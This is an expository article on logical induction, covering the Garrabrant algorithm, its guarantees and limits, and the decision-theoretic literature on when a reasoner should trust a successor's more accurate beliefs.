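Budgeter turns any trader into one that can never lose more than a chosen whole number of dollars, b. If the original trader's net worth has ever fallen to −b or lower in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all further trades. Otherwise, it shrinks the day's trade just enough to keep the total loss within b in every plausible world. Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader is already $3 down in some plausible world. If the day's trade could lose another $8 in that world, Budgeter cuts the whole trade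 to a quarter of its size, so that it could lose only $2. Budgeter does not change any trader whose losses stay below b. A trader that exploits the reasoner risks only a limited amount, so some budget is large enough never to affect it.

TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. No program can always determine whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a pair's program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program doesn't produce a valid strategy, it makes no trade for that pair. The list includes every efficient trader.

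Trader number k joins the firm on day k. The firm includes a copy of it for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies each copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). The firm can add up the trades of these infinitely many copies in finite time. By any given day, a trader has traded only a limited amount, so all copies with large enough budgets make the same trades.

The weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, because the copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all values of k and b. The weights also ensure that if any efficient trader could gain without limit, the firm would too. For example, trader 3's copy with a budget of $5 has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. If that copy's net worth reaches $25,600, it contributes $100 to the firm. The other copies can't have lost more than $2, so the firm has at least $98.

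The complete algorithm runs TradingFirm and MarketMaker in turn. On day n, TradingFirm uses the past prices to produce a combined strategy, and MarketMaker finds prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If an efficient trader exploited the prices, the firm's gains would be unlimited, so no such trader exists. This proves the main theorem, which states that for every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of belief states that satisfies the logical induction criterion.

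The proof also limits how much each trader's copies can be worth. Since the firm gains less than $1 and its other copies lose at most $2, the copy of trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 3 with a budget of $5, the limit is $768. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, it is about $7.6 × 10³⁰. A pattern that only a trader late in the list detects could therefore go uncorrected for an extremely long time.

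Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on Yuan's post, calls the combined trader a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not itself efficient. The reasoner can withstand polynomial-time traders partly because it takes as long as it needs to simulate them. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm is not for practical use.

The algorithm also has no built-in understanding of what the sentences mean. Its input from the deductive process amounts to statements such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the numbered items could be the pixels of a webcam picture, and the same algorithm would learn to predict the picture.

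### Comparison with the classical Dutch book condition

The classical condition forbids any set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss, even if only a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than the reasoner could find it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the logical induction criterion as a weaker version of this condition.

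The logical induction criterion excludes only gains that an efficient trader can find and repeat without limit. Suppose traders can bet on day n on whether digit number 2ⁿ of pi is a 7, and that no efficient method predicts these digits. If the price is 10 cents, a trader with unlimited time could calculate each digit, buy only the winning shares, and gain about 90 cents on each. The criterion allows this because the trader isn't efficient. But it doesn't allow the reasoner to keep the price at 30 cents, because an efficient trader could then sell shares without knowing any of the digits and gain about 20 cents a share on average, as long as it limited the number of unsettled bets.

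The criterion also allows losses that eventually stop. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and the reasoner prices that claim at 10 cents. Some efficient trader has this digit in its program and gains 90 cents on every share it buys. The reasoner must eventually correct the price, but it could take a million days to do so and still satisfy the criterion.

A reasoner who hardly thinks can pass Pettigrew's weakened version of the Dutch book condition by ruling out almost nothing. Logical induction prevents this, because the deductive process keeps ruling out worlds whether or not the reasoner thinks for itself. But someone has to choose the process, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the framework doesn't explain why a reasoner should trust one set of axioms over another.

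### Seventeen desiderata

Before proposing the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only properties 1 and 12, and proved that versions of properties 2 to 11 follow.

| | Desideratum | What it asks for | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities as they develop | Built in |
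| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the probabilities obey the laws of probability | Follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | They nearly obey those laws before then | Follows |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim gets the frequency with which similar claims are true | Follows |
| 5 | Calibration | About 80% of the claims given 80% are true | Follows |
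| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No probability stays at 0 or 1 without a refutation or proof | Follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a positive probability as a whole | Follows |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, the reasoner matches an ideal mixture of all computable predictors, up to a constant factor | Follows |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities approximately follow Bayes' theorem | Follows |
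| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Follows |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Built in |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief that every number has a property approaches certainty as the confirmed examples approach all numbers | Not met |
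| 14 | Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its effort to claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | Facts known long ago can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

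The proofs that a property follows from the criterion assume that a reasoner lacks the property and construct an efficient trader that exploits the failure. A single condition about betting yields ten properties that people had proposed for different reasons, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something general. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of these properties, because several hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink slowly.

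Failing number 15 would matter to anyone with a particular question. A mathematician can't tell the algorithm to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, because it spreads its effort over all sentences and traders in a fixed order. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate number 16 with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem is proved, standard logic lets anything follow from the assumption that it is false. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about such questions before the proof is found, but no theorem guarantees it.

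No reasoner could have all 17 properties, because properties 1, 2 and 13 are incompatible. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that properties 1, 6 and 13 also conflict with a very weak form of property 2. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves a related result that helps explain the conflict. It uses a stronger form of property 13, the *Gaifman condition*, which covers claims of any complexity. The condition requires the probability that every number has a given property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it.

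Peano arithmetic can prove any claim that a finite calculation confirms, so coherence gives such claims probability 1. If every number has a property that a calculation can check, each instance has probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the general claim probability 1 too. Repeating this step for increasingly complex claims gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. No program can compute these probabilities, or even approach them in the limit, because a formula of arithmetic could then define which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do this.

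Mercier and colleagues show that, without the Gaifman condition, there are coherent probabilities that a program can approach in the limit but never compute outright. Logical inductors approach probabilities of this kind, and the property they give up is number 13. Peano arithmetic is consistent if no proof in it, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If it is consistent, the deductive process can confirm for one length after another that no proof of that length ends in a contradiction, but a logical inductor's probability that this holds for every length still settles below 1.

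## What logical induction guarantees, and why no finite test can check it

A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a limit, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limiting prices are coherent. Every theorem gets probability 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and if φ and ψ can't both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

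If the prices settled at incoherent values, a trader could wait until the deductive process had shown how the sentences were related, and then make the same risk-free profit every day.

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own. A program that gives every sentence probability 0 until the deductive process releases it also ends up certain of every theorem, but only by copying the process. A good reasoner should recognise patterns before it sees the proofs.

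### Learning faster than proof

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be the claim that it outputs one of these numbers on input n. Running the program on input n proves φₙ, but suppose this takes 10ⁿ⁻¹ days, so that φ₂₀ stays unproved until day 10¹⁹. Even so, a theorem called *provability induction* guarantees that a logical inductor's probability for φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The guarantee holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out, however long their proofs are.

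The proof starts from the assumption that the price of φₙ on day n is below 95 cents for infinitely many n. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share, holds it until the process proves the sentence, and then repeats. It gains at least 5 cents each time and never risks more than 95 cents, so it exploits the reasoner. The full proof uses a version of this trader that reacts continuously to prices.

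Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked the claims Srinivasa Ramanujan made without proof. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to trust later claims that he could not yet verify.

The trader in the proof would profit extremely slowly. If it buys φ₂₀ on day 20, it waits until day 10¹⁹ for its first 5 cents. If it then buys that day's sentence, the next payment comes around day 10^(10¹⁹). Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and cleverer traders could profit faster, but this argument gives no reason to expect a reasoner to learn the pattern within any practical time.

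Similar traders enforce relationships between claims. The program's output on input n is exactly one of 0, 1 and 2, so the probabilities of the three possible outputs must add up to 1. The sum of the probabilities that a logical inductor gives these outputs on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet run the program on input n. A logical inductor could therefore give 100% to two incompatible outputs before running the program for a few inputs, but not for infinitely many.

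On any given day, the probabilities can still be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that on day 17 assigns 12% to "φ and ψ" but 1% to ψ. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ divides the first number by the second, which gives 1,200%. They cap such results at 100% and prove that the capped conditional probabilities still form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

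### Unpredictable digits

Logical induction also explains why 10% is a sensible probability for a distant digit of pi being a 7. Suppose the nth claim is that some digit of pi, much too distant to compute by day n, is a 7. Suppose also that 7s make up 10% of these digits, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the reasoner's probabilities, can pick out an infinite selection of them with a different share of 7s. The probability the reasoner assigns to the nth claim on day n then approaches 10% as n grows, because an efficient trader could exploit any error that kept recurring.

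Garrabrant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense. The theorem also doesn't cover any single digit. A logical inductor could give a 90% probability to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit being a 7 for the first million days, as long as it eventually stopped making such mistakes.

### A good reasoner that looks badly calibrated

Logical inductors are also calibrated, under certain conditions. Suppose we record, on day n, the probability of the nth sentence in a sequence of sentences that the axioms settle. Among the sentences that receive about 80%, the fraction that are true comes close to 80% infinitely often as the list grows. This fraction may not approach a limit, but if it does, the limit is about 80%.

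A reasoner can easily fake calibration, for example by giving 80% to some claims that are certainly true in order to balance overconfidence elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, *unbiasedness*. If an efficient rule uses the prices to select infinitely many of the sentences, and the average gap between probability and truth on that selection approaches a limit, the limit is 0. If such a rule could pick out the certain claims in the example, the average gap on them would be 20 percentage points, which unbiasedness rules out.

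The condition about limits matters, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a sequence they call *clusters*. The first cluster has one sentence, and each later cluster has ten times as many as the one before. The sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a single digit of pi is even. That digit is so distant that the reasoner has to give every sentence in the cluster a probability before anyone can compute the answer. If the reasoner can't predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for each sentence.

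The table shows what happens to a reasoner that always says 50% if the clusters are alternately true and false.

| Cluster | Sentences in cluster | Truth value | True so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 91% |

Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so it dominates the record. Whatever the digits are, the fraction true so far is below 40% or above 60% on at least 90% of the days in every cluster after the first. A tester who later computed the answers and checked calibration as of a random day would probably conclude that the reasoner was terrible. Forecasts about American politics that all depend on one election have the same problem, but here every cluster is larger than the last, so collecting more data never solves it.

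A tester can solve this problem by grading only sentences far enough apart for the reasoner to work out each answer before it has to forecast the next. A logical inductor's average bias on those sentences then approaches zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call this spacing condition *good feedback*.

### No deadline for learning

Garrabrant and colleagues describe much of this learning as "timely", by which they mean that the reasoner eventually stops lagging behind the sequence of sentences, however long that takes. For any margin of error, there is some day N after which the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of the right probability. N can be a thousand or a number too large to write down.

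No program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence below 100%, a deadline after which a logical inductor's probability for that theorem always stays above that level. If one could, anyone could find out whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. One of the searches would have to succeed, because the probability of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 100%. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems. This applies to every logical inductor, though it doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower families of claims.

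The paper doesn't give a running time for its algorithm either, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing time spent each day and the number of days needed to learn, and they leave its size as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticizes the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task. The theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources could do.

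### Why a finite record proves nothing

A tester can't treat even a long record of bad answers as evidence that a reasoner isn't a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of belief states differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its probabilities to 0 on day 23.

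The proof turns a trader that exploits one sequence into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader has a list of the old prices for the days that differ, and it uses them in place of the real ones, so it makes the same trades as the original. The two traders' net worths can differ only by a fixed amount, which comes from the altered days, so if one can gain without limit at limited risk, so can the other.

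Any finite record of a reasoner's probabilities is the beginning of some logical inductor and also of some reasoner that isn't one. Suppose a tester watches two reasoners for a million days. The first gives every sentence probability 0 for those million days, then gives the probabilities that the logical induction algorithm would give on each later day. The second follows the algorithm for the million days, then gives every sentence probability 0 forever. The first is a logical inductor and the second isn't, even though the second has a much better record when the test ends.

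This problem is more basic than the one Sandroni found with tests of forecasters. An ignorant forecaster can pass Sandroni's tests by choosing its forecasts cleverly. The logical induction criterion places no requirement on any finite set of days, so any forecasts on those days are compatible with it. To establish that a successor meets the criterion, a tester has to examine how the successor works instead of its answers.

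The criterion also can't rank two reasoners that both meet it. The original algorithm and a copy that outputs nonsense for its first million days both qualify, though the original is clearly better. A reasoner that meets the criterion isn't always better than one that doesn't, either. The copy passes, but a reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 99 cents forever and is excellent in every other way fails, because a trader can gain a cent a day from that price.

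### Weaker, universal and rival versions

A reasoner can fail the criterion by being certain of theorems before they are proved. Suppose a reasoner gave every theorem probability 1 from the first day. On day n, a trader picks a theorem that the deductive process has not yet proved, such as a very long but correct sum, and sells n shares in it for $1 each. No share can be worth more than $1, so the trader can't lose. But until the proof appears, the theorem is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has gained n dollars. Its plausible gains therefore have no upper limit, so it exploits the reasoner.

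Researchers have discussed a weaker criterion that accepts some reasoners whose probabilities never change. They have also pointed out that the original criterion concerns one deductive process at a time. Under the weaker criterion, a programmer who knew what a particular process would release could build the answers into a program, which would pass without learning anything. A *universal* criterion prevents this by requiring one method to succeed whatever process supplies the proofs, as the logical induction algorithm does. According to unpublished work, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one for every process. If that is right, the universal versions of the two criteria accept the same methods, but neither sets a deadline by which a method must succeed.

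Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a similar criterion for decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward. A set of hypotheses competes for the agent's trust. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
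- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one example, each round offers a choice between a known payment of x dollars and a bet that pays $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 50 cents on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 49 cents. The same holds for promises of 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn the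 larger of x and 50 cents, which requires taking the known payment when x is above 50 cents and the bet when x is below.

This theory covers choices as well as beliefs, and it lets the user specify the hypotheses, which could be all computer programs of up to 8 megabytes. But it also guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. The agent need not treat the digits as even odds at the start, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Here too, a finite record can't show whether an agent meets the criterion, because changing its first thousand rounds and leaving the rest alone shifts each running total by a fixed amount and doesn't change long-run averages.

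Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction ignores the structure of claims about "some number" and "every number", and they show why such claims are hard to bet on or score. For example, the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number is false, but it looks true to a tester who checks only the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at every other cut-off, so a tester who keeps extending the check gets the wrong answer every time. They prove that for claims that alternate between "some" and "every" at least four times, no computable scoring procedure always approaches the correct log score, even if it revises its scores as it learns more.

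Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's alternative treats a claim as a game. Whoever holds a share in "some number has property P" may exchange it for a share in the claim that at least one number on a finite list of their choice has P. For a claim about every number, the opponent chooses the list. Repeated exchanges lead to a claim that a finite calculation can settle. But the price then reflects how well traders expect to play the game, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present the detailed construction as a theoretical framework, though they suggest that an ordinary auction market could implement the basic idea.

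### What a finite version would need

The criterion doesn't limit how much a trader can gain by a particular day, but the algorithm does, through the weights it gives the traders in its firm. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, the limit is about $7.6 × 10³⁰, which is too large to be useful. A trader who gained 50 cents a day would take about 4 × 10²⁸ years to reach it.

Different weights would help a little. The proof still works if the firm replaces the factors 2^(−k) in the traders' weights with 1/(k(k + 1)), which also add up to 1. The limit for trader 100 then falls to about $60,600. But the algorithm has to list every possible program, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits. A trader with a fairly short program could therefore be so far down the list that its limit would again be enormous.

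A usable version would instead name a set of traders, a horizon and a profit limit. Suppose there are 100 named traders, each with a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/100. The firm still gains less than $1 in total, and any 99 of the traders can lose at most 99 cents of its money. Each trader's weighted gain is therefore below $1.99, so its own gain is below $199. That limit averages almost $2 a day over a horizon of 100 days, but only about 2 cents a day over 10,000 days.

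A tester could run these 100 traders against a successor's recorded probabilities for 10,000 days and reject the successor if any of them ever gained $199 or more in a plausible world. This test gives a result by a known date and can rank two successors by the most any trader gained from each. The arbitrage tests of language models are similar, but they check for sure profits from a single set of answers rather than from patterns that emerge over time.

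Passing would show only that these 100 strategies failed to make large profits. A pattern that none of them is designed to exploit could go uncorrected throughout the test. A developer who knew the strategies could also train a successor against them, so the tester would have to keep some secret.

Building a reasoner that is certain to pass is harder than running the test. The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list after another. For ten sentences priced in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ possible lists, or about 10²⁰, and possibly none is precise enough. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of simple, fast traders, then using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. In 2016 they left open whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

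## When a reasoner should expect its successor to be more accurate

Someone deciding whether to adopt an upgrade could ask the old reasoner whether it expects its successor's probabilities to score better than its own. The old reasoner may know a good deal about how the successor works.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a reasoner expects its own probability for a claim to score better than any other probability. For example, under the Brier score, where lower is better, a reasoner that gives a claim probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for its own answer and 0.25 for a successor known to say 0.9. The reasoner therefore seems bound to regard every disagreement as the successor's mistake and to reject any upgrade that would change its mind.

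### Self-endorsement

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compared the problem to consumer magazines that rank one another. Readers would have to know which magazine to trust before they could use the rankings to choose one. Lewis called a method of forming beliefs *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If a method estimates that a rival is more accurate, people who trust the method ought to switch, so their trust in it can't be stable. But immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method, because it is "too easy to come by". Lewis's example is a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

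Under a strictly proper scoring rule, every coherent reasoner is immodest, meaning that it expects its own probabilities to score better than any different ones it knows a rival holds. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a successor that says 0.9 expects to score 0.09 and expects its predecessor's 0.7 to score 0.13. But a reasoner's expected score for itself doesn't measure its accuracy. A forecaster who gives rain a 99% chance on every day of a drought expects a score of 0.0099, while a much better forecaster who says 5% expects 0.0475.

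Lewis tried to use immodesty to choose among a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. These methods estimate how common each kind of thing is by adding λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, to the real ones. Lewis calculated that, for any given evidence, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method when accuracy is measured by squared error. But if everything observed is of one kind, that value is 0. After drawing a single red ball from an urn, a reasoner using this method would be certain that the next ball is red. Critics replied that Lewis's calculation included possibilities that the evidence had ruled out, and that without them every method in the family is immodest.

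### Answers the reasoner does not know yet

The puzzle assumes that the reasoner knows what its successor will say and still believes 0.7. Before an upgrade, it usually doesn't know. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that the successor will say 0.9 and a 25% chance that it will say 0.1. Suppose it also thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true if the successor says 0.9 and 10% likely if it says 0.1. The successor's expected Brier score is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in either case, much better than the 0.21 the reasoner expects from its own forecast of 0.7.

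A reasoner might assign a claim probability 0.7 while expecting its successor to assign it 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 0.1 with probability 0.25. These beliefs are consistent, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the reasoner later learns that the successor assigns 0.9, it will move to 0.9 too, and they will no longer disagree. It can therefore expect the successor to be more accurate without knowing of any particular claim on which the successor is right and it is wrong.

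The expected improvement of 0.12 equals the variance of the successor's answer, so a reasoner that trusts its successor expects a larger improvement when that answer is likely to move further from its own present belief. If the reasoner instead thinks the claim is 70% likely whatever the successor says, it expects the same movement to make the successor less accurate, with a score of 0.33, which is 0.12 worse than its own.

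In 1967, I. J. Good proved a similar result, that a coherent reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before a decision, and expects to do better if the evidence might change the decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces Good's proof to the order of two operations. Let g(k, j) be the value of choosing act j when the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. A reasoner that decides first has to choose one act for all cases, so it expects

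max over j of Σₖ g(k, j).

A reasoner that looks first can choose the best act in each case, so it expects

Σₖ (max over j of g(k, j)),

which is never smaller.

The successor's answer can serve as the evidence. Suppose an official must decide whether to close a road that may flood. The loss is 0.6 for a needless closure and 0.4 for a flood on an open road. If the official puts the probability of a flood at 70%, the better choice is to close the road, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Now suppose the official expects the successor to answer 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 0.1 with probability 0.25. An official who waits will close the road after an answer of 0.9 and leave it open after 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.055. If the losses were 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the official would leave the road open after either answer, and waiting would gain nothing.

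Good's proof makes several assumptions that Skyrms spells out. Gathering the evidence must not affect the outcome, as striking a match to check that it is dry does by using up the match. The reasoner must also be certain that it will respond sensibly to the evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to have a worm put in his brain by his captor. The worm will make him treat every experimental result as its opposite, so he should not want his later self to make decisions.

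Skyrms shows that the argument still works when the reasoner expects no new observations and will only think for longer. The main requirement is that its present and later probabilities satisfy

P_now(q | P_later = ρ) = ρ(q).

In words, if the reasoner supposes that its later probabilities will be ρ, it now gives every claim q the probability ρ(q). Bas van Fraassen defended this requirement in 1984 as the *reflection principle*. The trusting reasoner in the example satisfies it, and the prisoner does not.

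### Total trust

Reflection is often too strict. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out that a reasoner can't satisfy it if the successor might be unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose the successor is only 90% sure that its probabilities are what they are. A reasoner that supposes the successor has those probabilities is 100% sure that it has them, so the reasoner can't agree with the successor about everything, as Reflection requires.

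Reflection also rules out successors that are useful but slightly miscalibrated. Suppose a reasoner assigns a claim a probability of 50%. It expects its successor to assign 100% with chance 1/4, 60% with chance 1/2, and 0% with chance 1/4. It thinks the successor will be right whenever the successor is certain, but that the claim would still be only 50% likely if the successor said 60%. Reflection fails because it requires the reasoner to consider the claim 60% likely in that case. Yet the reasoner expects the successor's squared error to be 0.13 and its own to be 0.25.

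Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition. It covers any quantity X, such as next week's rainfall, and compares expected values, or *estimates*. A reasoner *totally trusts* its successor about X if, for every number t,

E(X | the successor's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t, and
E(X | the successor's estimate of X is at most t) ≤ t,

whenever the reasoner gives the condition a positive probability. E stands for the old reasoner's expected value. Supposing that the successor's estimate is high makes the reasoner's own estimate at least as high, but the two don't have to match.

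For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimates are probabilities. The slightly miscalibrated successor passes. The claim is true with probability 2/3 if the successor's estimate is at least 60%, and with probability 1/3 if the estimate is at most 60%.

The main theorem about accuracy concerns strictly proper scores for estimates, such as squared error. It assumes that there are finitely many possible situations, that the reasoner and its successor are both coherent, and that the scores meet a technical continuity condition.

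*A reasoner totally trusts its successor about X if and only if, under every strictly proper score for estimates of X, it expects the successor's estimate to score at least as well as its own.*

The expected scores are equal only if the reasoner is certain that the successor's estimate will match its own. Benjamin Levinstein proved the version for yes-or-no claims in 2019.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that a reasoner totally trusts its successor about every quantity exactly when it would let the successor make any decision on its behalf. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a version of the accuracy theorem that scores all of a reasoner's opinions together. The scores, due to Jason Konek, add up the losses from bad bets the reasoner would accept and the gains it would miss by refusing good bets, and different scores weight the bets differently. A reasoner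 totally trusts its successor about every quantity exactly when it expects the successor to be at least as accurate as itself under every strictly proper score of this kind.

### Cases where trust fails

Suppose a reasoner assigns a claim 70% probability and knows that its successor will assign it 90%. The reasoner doesn't totally trust its successor about that claim, because supposing that the successor assigns at least 90% leaves the reasoner at 70%. The same is true if it knows only that the successor will assign at least 80%. Dorst and colleagues show that a failure of total trust exposes the reasoner to a Dutch book across the upgrade. In the 90% case, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the old reasoner for 75 cents and sell an identical one to the successor for 85 cents, for a sure profit of 10 cents.

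Trust can also fail when the Brier score favours the successor. Suppose, as before, that the successor will say 0.9 with chance 0.75 and 0.1 with chance 0.25, but the reasoner thinks it is slightly overconfident. The reasoner expects the claim to be 86% likely after an answer of 0.9 and 22% likely after 0.1. The successor's expected Brier score is then 0.138, still better than the reasoner's 0.21. But an official who should close the road only if the chance of a flood is above 88%, and who relies on the successor, would close it whenever the successor said 90%, although the reasoner thinks the chance would then be only 86%. The expected loss is higher with the successor's answer (0.099) than with the reasoner's own 70% (0.084).

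A proper rule that gives most of its weight to thresholds between 86% and 90% would therefore favour the old reasoner. This is why the theorem requires the preference for the successor to hold under every proper rule. A reasoner that measures accuracy only by the Brier score can reasonably prefer this successor without totally trusting it.

The successor's average answer can match the reasoner's belief even when trust fails badly. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a reasoner gives a claim 50% and knows that the successor will say 20% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. The successor's average answer is also 50%, but its Brier score is certain to be 0.64, while the reasoner's is 0.25. The successor's answers would be very useful to someone who reversed them, but nobody should let the successor make decisions.

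A final example shows why trusting a successor about yes-or-no claims isn't enough. Exactly one of A, B and C is true, and the successor's probabilities depend on which. A bet wins $29 if A is true, loses $3 if B is true and loses $13 if C is true.

| Reasoner | A | B | C | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reasoner | 17% | 56% | 27% | −$0.26 |
| Successor if A is true | 45% | 10% | 45% | $6.90 |
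| Successor if B is true | 15% | 70% | 15% | $0.30 |
| Successor if C is true | 30% | 10% | 60% | $0.60 |

For every yes-or-no claim about A, B and C, the old reasoner expects the successor to be at least as accurate under every proper rule. But it knows that the successor will accept the bet whatever the truth is, and it expects the bet to lose money. A reasoner that judged its successor one claim at a time could therefore approve a successor whose decisions it would reject.

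### A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs

These results assume that the old reasoner is coherent, which in mathematics would require it to know every theorem already. Garrabrant and colleagues prove approximate versions for logical inductors.

Let φₙ be the nth sentence in a sequence that an efficient program can write out, and let f(n) be a day after day n, chosen by a rule that is easy enough to compute. The first result is that

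Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)),

where Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n and the difference between the two sides approaches 0 as n grows. The inductor's probability today is close to what it expects its probability to be later. If it can tell that it will give these sentences 90%, it learns to give them about 90% already.

The *self-trust theorem* goes further. For probabilities pₙ that an efficient rule can generate, perhaps from the inductor's own prices,

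Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is pₙ or less, rises smoothly just above pₙ, and then stays at 1. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right approaches 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues give the rough meaning as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

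The inductor now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on later giving it more than 95%. This closely resembles total trust about a yes-or-no claim.

For example, suppose an inductor gives a sentence 30% today and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later give it more than 95%. It should then give at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to the sentence being true and its later probability being that high. This approximate bound is less reliable when the later high probability is very unlikely. If its chance is 0.1%, the theorem's lower bound is below 0.001, so even a tiny error could hide a complete lack of trust in the later probability.

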